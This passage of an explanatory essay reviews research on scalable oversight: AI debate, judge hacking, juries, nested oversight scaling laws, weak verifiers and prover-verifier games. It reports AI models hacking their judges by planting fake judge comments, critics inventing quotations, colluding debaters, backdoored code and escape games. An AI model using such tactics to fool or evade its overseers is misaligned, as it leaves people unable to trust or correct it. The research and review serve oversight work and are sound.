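Suppose there are ten switches, and the judge thinks each is equally likely to be on or off. The question is whether all ten are on, and they are. Each debater has five turns. The honest debater reveals five of the switches, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge then thinks there is a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, that the other five are all on. Both debaters can predict this, so both do best by answering "about 3%".

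The judge in this model doesn't consider that the debaters choose what to reveal. If the opponent never pointed to a switch that was off, a shrewder judge would conclude that there wasn't one.

On other questions, whoever speaks last has the advantage. If the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, and the judge expects most to be off, each switch revealed to be on reverses the verdict. A dishonest debater can also waste time by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater then has to spend one or more turns explaining the solution, and may run out of turns.

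Kovařík and Carey suggest a test that an overseer could use without knowing the subject. If the result changes a lot when the debaters speak in the opposite order, the debate probably isn't a reliable way to find the truth. Passing the test proves little, though. In the example where all ten switches are on, the order makes no difference, but the answer is still badly wrong.

### What happens when the premises fail

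The judge's errors mustn't favour falsehood. If judges make random mistakes, several of them can vote. But suppose every judge is wrong about just one of the 32 facts and believes that 27 is prime. Alice chooses where to put her extra prime, so she can steer the whole debate to 27 and win every time. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't solve this problem, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens when the judge is wrong about some set of questions. An enhanced person who had studied human psychology could be very good at finding those questions.

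Debaters also need comparable abilities, except where the honest one can check a complete written argument. If Bob can't count primes, he has to guess which half is wrong in each round. He has a 1 in 32 chance of guessing correctly five times in a row, and almost no chance of doing so 100 times. Irving and colleagues avoid this problem by having the same AI system play both sides. But the most capable mind in a society may have no equal except a copy of itself, and a copy is likely to share its aims.

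Debate assumes that the debaters have opposed interests. But two enhanced persons asked whether enhanced persons need stricter limits might both prefer the same false answer. If so, neither would expose the other, even if they had never discussed it.

The debaters could also collude. In the prime example, Bob could deliberately challenge the range from 0 to 15, where Alice's count is correct, and the judge would declare her the winner. A prize for winning doesn't prevent this if Alice can pay more. If Bob would earn 100 by exposing a lie worth 1,000 to her, she can offer him 500 and both gain. A court could raise the prize for exposing ordinary frauds, but it could hardly outbid someone whose lie would give them control of the whole society. Banning private messages between the debaters may not stop such a deal. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even honest debaters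 can leak information through the debate itself.

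## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger debaters

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This depends on the judge as well as the debaters, because a refutation helps only if the judge recognises it. Researchers usually test the claim by having two copies of a strong AI model argue about a question whose answer the researchers already know. A weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, reads the debate and decides which answer is right. The researchers then compare the judge's accuracy after debate with its accuracy unaided, or after consultancy, in which a single strong party argues for one answer. A judge guessing between two possible answers would be right 50% of the time.

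### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

The first attempts were in 2022, when Parrish and colleagues ran short debates about reading-comprehension passages. The debates did not make the judges more accurate, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

Later experiments succeeded by giving the debaters a passage that the judge couldn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people played the debaters, and judges did better after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used language models as debaters and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because a consultant argued for the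 wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicted it. In 14 of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge sided with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence.

Tests in which only the debaters can read a passage favour debate, because one well-chosen quotation can settle the question. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tried tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, and on those debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The researchers read 12 debates about logic problems in which their strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

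In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training models to win debates made judges slightly more accurate, by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade brought no such gain.

### People judging a stronger model

Carro and colleagues tested people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant acted as a judge and chose between two specific statements, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words, and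 the judge chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A separate group questioned a single Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for either the true or the false statement. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have improved from 41.3% to about 50%, which is more than half of the gain seen with debate. The experiment had 507 participants across five conditions, but the percentages for this condition fit a group of 92, of whom 53 were right at the end. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Debate probably corrected some false beliefs, but the result is weak evidence that a person reading one of these debates judges better than chance.

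Judges' confidence was more informative. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who judged alone with those who later discussed the debate in groups, and 61.3% of their verdicts after the debate were right. Among verdicts with a confidence rating of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0%, and just 27.6% of all the verdicts met it. An overseer could act on confident verdicts and investigate the rest further, although a dishonest debater who knew this would try to make the judge confident.

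### AI judges and the habit of checking

The same debates helped AI judges less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which might be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate, and the debaters could talk them out of a right answer.

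Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold true or false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with false beliefs were right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with false beliefs improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the judges were instructed both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate was convincing enough.

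*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a more useful clue to when debate helps. A strong model, the proposer, answers a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defends its answer. A second copy of the model acts as critic and says whether it agrees with the answer. Neither has to defend an answer it considers wrong. The judge sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is correct.

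They scored judges by macro-F1 because a judge that approves everything can still have high accuracy. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct answers that receive that verdict. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the F1 for "incorrect", which is calculated the same way. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only 41%, the average of 82% for "correct" and 0% for "incorrect".

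| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater's score alone | Judge's score alone | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
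| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (may be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (may be chance) |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it became much better at judging a stronger model's solutions once it had a critic. In the three successful pairings, the improvement came mostly from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have approved.

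According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the three successful pairings, the judges almost always worked through the problem themselves. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less once there was a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had checked for itself in 67–82% of cases after consultancy but only 16–31% after debate. It tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony.

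Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so nobody can tell which matters more, and there were only five pairings. In a later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues describe the pattern as a threshold of ability that the judge must reach. An overseer may not need to be as capable as the debaters, but it does need to be able to test an objection.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict in the successful pairings, where judges who read only the opening statements agreed with judges who read the whole debate in 94–99% of cases. In the theory, further rounds narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it. Here, a single independent critique provided nearly all the benefit, so this kind of oversight would require few resources.

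### What debaters learn when winning pays

The models in those experiments followed instructions for a single conversation. A model that practises against the same judge many thousands of times can discover that judge's weaknesses and may learn to win approval by exploiting them instead of by being right. Researchers call this judge hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed reward hacking develop during training. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model by rewarding it for answers that another AI approves. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the solver, on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. It wasn't trained during the experiment, so it couldn't learn to resist the solver's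 tricks. It judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the fraction of those judgements that approved the solution, so six approvals gave 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also practised as a critic, whose objections the judge read before deciding. The critic received the rest of the reward, 0.25 in this example.

| What the training rewarded | Peak accuracy on new problems |
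|---|---|
| The judge's approval, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge's approval, after a debate | 74.7% |
| Matching the true answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between relying on the weak judge and knowing the true answers, though that is only two percentage points. Its effect after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell, whereas accuracy stayed near its peak when there was a critic. The experimenters could see the fall because they had the true answers. An overseer without those answers would see only rising approval and wouldn't know when to stop.

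The solver began to use crude tricks, such as inserting comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

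Adding a critic created a second party with a reason to hack the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. But a short critique may leave out the explanation that a weak judge needs, so the limit could also help a subtle lie go undetected. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the organisers restrict the players in some way.

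The word limit didn't make the critic honest, either. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose whenever the judge rejected one, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy close to its level with the normal judge.

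In another test, a critic received rewards for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The model could be trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned to persuade the judge only slowly. This casts some doubt on Irving and colleagues' central claim, since a debater who knows that an answer is wrong may still struggle to convince a weak judge.

Debate training doesn't always reduce hacking. Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. They suspect the results differed because Wells and colleagues used easier problems and had to restrict the solver's reasoning to leave it room to improve.

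Hacking does not require training either. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found the same pattern when generating many answers to coding and competition-maths problems and selecting the ones the judge preferred. An enhanced person could do something similar by drafting a thousand defences and trying each on a model of the judge.

### Rhetoric and prior beliefs

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that a judge's random errors should average out during training because they reward no particular trick, whereas a consistent preference for emotional arguments, for example, teaches debaters to make them. People have many consistent preferences of this kind.

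In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how four rhetorical tactics affect human judges. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty.

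Overall, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant, since fewer people saw each one. The devices helped whichever side used them, so they favour falsehood only if dishonest debaters use them more.

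A typical use of jargon may have less effect than the 8.6 points suggest, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the side with the device and none away from it. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the trick. A real opponent might have reduced the effect, since the 30% of judges who spotted which side was using a device chose that side 48% of the time, against 63% for the other judges.

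Judges were also right more often when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63%) than second (41%). This gap could be a serious effect of speaking order, which Kovařík and Carey proposed as a warning sign, or it could come from the four stories themselves, because the order was the same in every debate about a given story. Having the debaters swap places within each story would show which explanation is right.

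A judge's expectations can bias their assessment before any debate begins. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Spending about 20 minutes researching each question online made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, probably because finding support for one of its claims made the whole answer seem more reliable.

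These participants ended up 73–74% accurate, so accepting every answer would have worked at least as well. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing the model's answer and averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 of the others, although two did very badly. This group is too small to show that overseers should work alone first, but the idea is worth testing. An overseer who knows that an enhanced person is nearly always right will have the same bias, and a stronger reason for it.

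Hearing both sides may help people when a model is wrong. In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question a model about similar problems. Those who first read arguments for both answers were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

### Juries and voting

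Several judges can outperform one if they make different mistakes. Three judges who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, will reach the right majority verdict 64.8% of the time. If they all err on the same questions, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and adding more judges who share those errors doesn't help.

Human juries did well in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighted voting, in which a confident person's vote counts for more, raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best human result in the study. These figures measure the accuracy of groups, not individuals, and come from regrouping verdicts that had already been collected. The result is well above guessing, but it needs an experiment designed to test it. Discussion did not improve accuracy. People in the discussion groups were 63.0% accurate after reading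 the debate and 62.2% after talking it over.

When a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give way, and in panels that didn't need a consensus, those who were right gave way more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%). In panels that mixed different models, judges who were right gave way less often (18.7%) than those who were wrong (25.8%). Discussion also raised the accuracy of panels of seven different models by six points. However, Carro and colleagues had also given the mixed judges different demographic profiles, so the choice of models may not explain the whole effect.

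Even different models share many errors. *SLMJury* (2026) compared ten juries, each with three small models, on judging whether answers were correct. The best jury scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55% at a third of the cost. This gives a society of digital persons a reason not to rely on a thousand copies of one trusted judge, since an argument that fooled one copy could fool them all.

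### Advisers who look for agreement

If judges are so easy to mislead, it might be better to have the debaters settle their disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 graduate-level questions on which two AI advisers disagreed and one was right. They compared debates, in which each adviser had to defend its original answer, with a cooperative procedure, in which the advisers looked for the exact point their disagreement depended on and either could adopt the other's answer.

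Weak judges, who scored about 20% alone, reached 62.1% with cooperative advisers and 49.2% with debaters. Choosing one of the two advisers' answers at random would have given 50%, so on average the debates did not help judges choose between them. Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different abilities, using one pair of advisers. The weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with cooperation than with debate, while stronger judges scored about three points higher with debate.

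But the weak judges did little judging. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. Always following the better adviser's first answer would have scored 64.6%. The cooperative procedure also assumes that the advisers are honest, since a judge who accepts every agreement would accept a lie they agreed on. Cooperation is therefore a poor way to find out whether strong advisers can be trusted, though it seems a good way to get advice from those the overseer already trusts.

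### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from differences in what the judges lacked. In the experiments with hidden passages, and for the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study, the judges lacked facts, which a debater can supply. If the judge can already see everything relevant, the debaters have to improve its reasoning, which works only if the judge can follow and test their arguments. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate helps most when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but not far weaker. Their human judges don't fit this neatly, since the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the widest and they still improved.

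How well debate performs also depends on what it is compared with. It easily beats a consultant who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, but a consultant who chooses its own answer and is usually right is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published experiment in which any such method had beaten this second kind of consultant with human judges and a modern leading model. Elasky and colleagues have since done so with AI judges.

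Training the debaters can change the result in either direction. Prompted debaters have not been trained to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so experiments with them may make debate look safer than it is. These experiments can also miss debate's main benefit, because Kenton and colleagues found that the critic mattered most after the solver had begun to exploit the judge.

### Wider gaps and real stakes

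All these judges could follow the subject. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve two-thirds of the problems, and the solver could solve about three-quarters at best. Carro and colleagues' human judges faced a wider gap in general ability, but they were asked short factual questions that didn't need long chains of reasoning. None of the experiments used an argument that would take the judge years to understand, as an enhanced person's might, or one with a flaw that neither debater could find. The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could score the judges. A court deciding whether an enhanced citizen's plan is safe would have no answer to check against, and might never learn that it had been wrong.

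The debaters had no personal stake in the outcome. Kenton and colleagues instructed some solvers to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to earn the reward. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A person with a goal outside the debate might not respond to the reward at all.

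## How far behind a checker can fall

All the judges in the debate experiments could follow the subject, so those experiments can't show at what point a judge becomes too weak to be useful. Finding that point requires an experiment in which the capability gap varies. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set language models of many abilities against each other in four games where one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it.

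### Ratings for guards and evaders

Engels and colleagues measured the gap with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player will win. If an overseer's rating is lower than its opponent's by some gap, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, one 400 points behind wins 9.1%, and one 800 points behind wins 1%.

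Engels and colleagues gave every model two ratings in each game, one as the guard and one as the evader, because hiding something and finding it are different skills. They compared both with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. A 400-point lead there means people prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

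They expected general ability to matter only in a middle range. Below some level, a player can't play the game at all, and a little more general ability doesn't help. Above some higher level, the player has nothing left to learn. Between those levels, the player's rating rises roughly in a straight line as general ability increases.

They tested this with a counting game. Two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. You can win by ending your turns on 1, 6, 11 and 16, because whatever your opponent adds, you can add enough to make five. If both players know this, whoever starts will win, and extra intelligence doesn't help. The models' ratings followed the predicted shape, with some irregularities among the weaker ones.

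If a task has an upper plateau and the overseer can reach it, the other party's remaining lead in intelligence doesn't matter. Interactive proofs are an extreme case. In the sum-check example with 100 variables, the verifier catches lies so reliably, however intelligent the prover is, that a guard would need a lead of about 14,600 points under the Elo formula to match it.

### Chains of overseers

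An overseer who can't check a much stronger mind might be able to check a slightly stronger one, which could then check the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The gap at each step is smaller than the one a single overseer would face, but oversight has to succeed at every step.

Suppose the first overseer is 400 points less capable than the last mind in the chain, and each extra point of general ability raises a model's guard rating and evader rating by one point each. The chance that oversight succeeds at every step of the chain then depends on whether the task favours guards. In the table, an advantage of 400 points means that a guard is rated 400 points higher than an evader with the same general ability.

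| Links in the chain | Gap in general ability at each link | Success with no advantage for guards | Success with a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

With no advantage, the guard at each of two links wins 24% of the time, so both win only 5.8% of the time. Extra links just give evaders more chances. With the advantage, each guard is effectively 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so both win 57.7% of the time. Four links do worse than two because the guards' better odds at each link don't make up for the extra links.

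Chains help more when the gap is larger. If the gap is 2,000 points and guards have the same 400-point advantage, a single overseer succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. A chain of ten links, the best number in this case, raises the success rate to 6.4%, but it still fails most of the time. Guards would need an advantage of about 1,100 points for a two-link chain to succeed 99% of the time, even across a gap of only 400 points.

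Under these assumptions, a chain of overseers can't do better than a single one unless the task favours guards. A society therefore can't fix a bad method of checking by adding intermediate overseers.

### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues used the models' ratings to estimate how often guards would succeed in each game across a 400-point gap, given the best number of links for that game.

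| Game | The guard's task | How ratings changed with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improved, evaders didn't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of six | Both improved, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both improved, evaders faster | 10.0% |
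| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Guards improved, evaders barely did | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right in half the debates, so a success rate of 51.7% is barely better than chance. In the other three games, guards who played at random would almost never win, so the actual guards' success rates of around 10% reflect some skill, but they are too low for any society to rely on.

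The ratings themselves are more encouraging for Debate and Wargames, where strong evaders did hardly any better than weak ones. The guard's success depended on its own capability and very little on how far it was behind the evader. In tasks like these, an overseer needs to be good enough, which is much easier than being smarter than everyone it oversees.

In Backdoor Code, by contrast, evaders gained more from extra ability than guards did, because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the guard.

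The design of the task therefore seems to matter as much as the gap in ability. In the formula, a 400-point advantage for guards exactly cancels a 400-point gap. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks that favour guards from the start and in which guards gain more from extra ability than evaders do. A society could change the task by requiring proof-carrying code, so that an inspector no longer has to read programs looking for backdoors. That could easily help more than any feasible increase in the inspector's intelligence.

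The percentages are much less reliable than this general lesson. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they cheated only because their instructions told them to. Their backdoors only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to people. Describing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. Chatbot Arena partly measures which answers people like, and the estimates assume that ratings keep rising in a straight line. The links in a real chain might affect one another, which could make the chain more or less reliable than calculated.

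### Repeated risk

An overseer has to succeed again and again. If each round of oversight has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of n rounds without a failure is 0.99^n, which drops below one half at 69 rounds. At one round a month, 69 rounds take less than six years. In a society of digital persons who run a thousand times faster than humans and hold a round in each of their own months, 69 rounds take about two days of human time.

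If each round fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after log(½)/log(1 − p) rounds, or roughly 0.69/p when p is small. To have a 99% chance of surviving a century of weekly rounds, a society would need a failure rate of about one in 500,000, which would require the guard to be about 2,300 Elo points ahead. Standards this strict already exist for other technologies. Engels and colleagues cite a US target for nuclear reactors of less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation.

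This arithmetic is alarming only when a single failure of oversight is permanent, and societies live with a lot of ordinary crime. A criminal imprisoned after one failed attempt also doesn't get 68 more tries. But other citizens can learn from that attempt, so the risk in each round may grow.

An overseer can reduce the number of dangerous rounds as well as the risk in each one. For example, a society could let enhanced persons propose changes to its shared computers once a year instead of once a day. This wouldn't help if the yearly proposals were so much larger that each was far harder to check.

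### Stronger authors make subtler mistakes

The models in Backdoor Code were trying to deceive the guard, but honest mistakes can also become harder to catch as the model making them gets stronger. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged solutions by all 15 without seeing the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

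Weak models often contradicted themselves, which gave the checker an obvious error to point out. A strong model was more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution read like a correct one.

Approval from such a checker adds very little evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a strong author is right 90% of the time, and the checker approves all of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones. Approved answers are then right only about 92% of the time. If the author's mistakes were as easy to spot as Llama's, that figure would be about 97%.

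A more capable checker didn't always help. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking them. But on hard maths problems, checkers levelled off at about 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems their own mistakes could lead them to reject correct solutions. Replacing a small checker, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o also helped little when a strong model had written the solution.

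This is a problem whether a policy enhances the overseers or relies on weaker ones. But the same 15 models served as authors and checkers, so no checker was more capable than the strongest author. A checker far more capable than that author might do much better.

An overseer can sometimes get good work by choosing a weaker author. On one set of fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 percentage points lower than the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o discarded the solutions it marked wrong, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. By the same reasoning, a society might give sensitive work to modestly enhanced people, whose mistakes its overseers can see, even when someone more brilliant is available.

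It isn't clear what would happen if a strong author tried hard to deceive the checker, because Zhou and colleagues studied accidental errors and the backdoors in the other experiment were crude. A deceptive author could deliberately make a mistake early on and then reason flawlessly from it.

### Combining weak checkers

Several weak checkers can do much better than one if somebody can work out which to trust. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four tests of maths, science and general knowledge. Their system, Weaver, then chose one answer using scores from 33 imperfect verifiers.

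| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Average the scores of ten highly ranked verifiers | 69.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect checker | 91.9% |

Averaging barely helped because the bad verifiers counted as much as the good ones. Weaver gives more accurate verifiers more weight. It needs an answer key for only about 1% of the questions because it estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree.

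For example, suppose there are three verifiers, each as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones. A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C agree 58% of the time, and B and C agree 56% of the time. If all three do better than guessing and their errors are independent, A must be 90% accurate, B 80% and C 60%. A and B are then both right 72% of the time and both wrong 2% of the time, which adds up to 74%. An overseer could rank its verifiers this way without knowing any of the answers.

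The errors have to be independent, though. If A and B share a blind spot, they will often agree when both are wrong, so both will look more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, because the verifiers shared biases on hard examples. Weaver also did poorly on some very difficult maths problems where few of the 100 answers were right.

Some of Weaver's verifiers were as large as the model that wrote the answers, so Weaver's success doesn't by itself show that small checkers are enough. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a checker about 175 times smaller than the answering model to imitate Weaver's verdicts, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. A checker can apparently be very small if it is trained on the verdicts of more capable checkers for a particular kind of question.

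Overseeing an enhanced person would be harder than Weaver's task, which was to choose among 100 honest attempts, many of them right. An overseer may have to accept or reject a single proposal, and its author may have picked it because it fools every verifier the overseer has.

### Training a strong mind to be checkable

How far a checker falls behind depends partly on how clearly the stronger party writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for getting the right answers to school maths problems. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

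Their remedy was a game between a large prover and a small verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In its helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

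The sneaky prover's tricks then become examples for the next verifier. Kirchner and colleagues aimed only for approximate completeness and soundness, and the soundness had to hold only against provers similar to the helpful one.

Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing falsehood, and its mistakes became subtler. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though that prover had practised only on a small model. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have had design flaws.

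The method worked when the verifier was trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. Within this range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the initial round, none of the attacks that Kirchner and colleagues tried beat a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, but two could still beat one trained with a thousandth until the fourth round. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's solutions were hard to follow.

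A verifier as large as the prover also did badly. It didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, an overseer that is almost a copy of the mind it oversees could be easier to deceive than a weaker one that thinks differently.

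The prover in the game was clearer but solved fewer problems, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the prover that was free to be obscure. Whether a society could train persons this way, or require them to be legible, is a separate question, but the loss in accuracy would give them a reason to object.

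Kim and Lee propose separating solving from explaining, so that making answers checkable doesn't reduce accuracy. A solver model is trained only to get the right answer. A translator model then puts the solver's work into a form that a small verifier can check, while a sneaky translator is trained to make wrong answers convincing. In their experiment, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, and the translator's versions were right 56.9% of the time. A prover trained in the ordinary game was right only 22.3% of the time.

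This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of its poor performance. They also used small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Still, the idea is attractive for enhanced people, who could think however they liked and pay somebody else to explain the result.

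A clear translation shows that an answer is right, but not how the solver reached it. That is enough for a maths problem, but not for a court that wants to know why somebody proposed a plan, since a person with a hidden motive could still give an excellent justification.

Both versions of the game also need problems with known answers, so that trainers can tell which solutions to reward. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many such problems would also write legible solutions to others, but they tested only school maths.

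### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weak supervisor could also try to train a strong mind to behave well without checking all its work, but the strong mind might copy the supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happens. A small model labelled a set of examples, making some errors, and a large model trained on those labels. Another copy of the large model trained on the correct labels for comparison.

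They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the copy with correct labels scores 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

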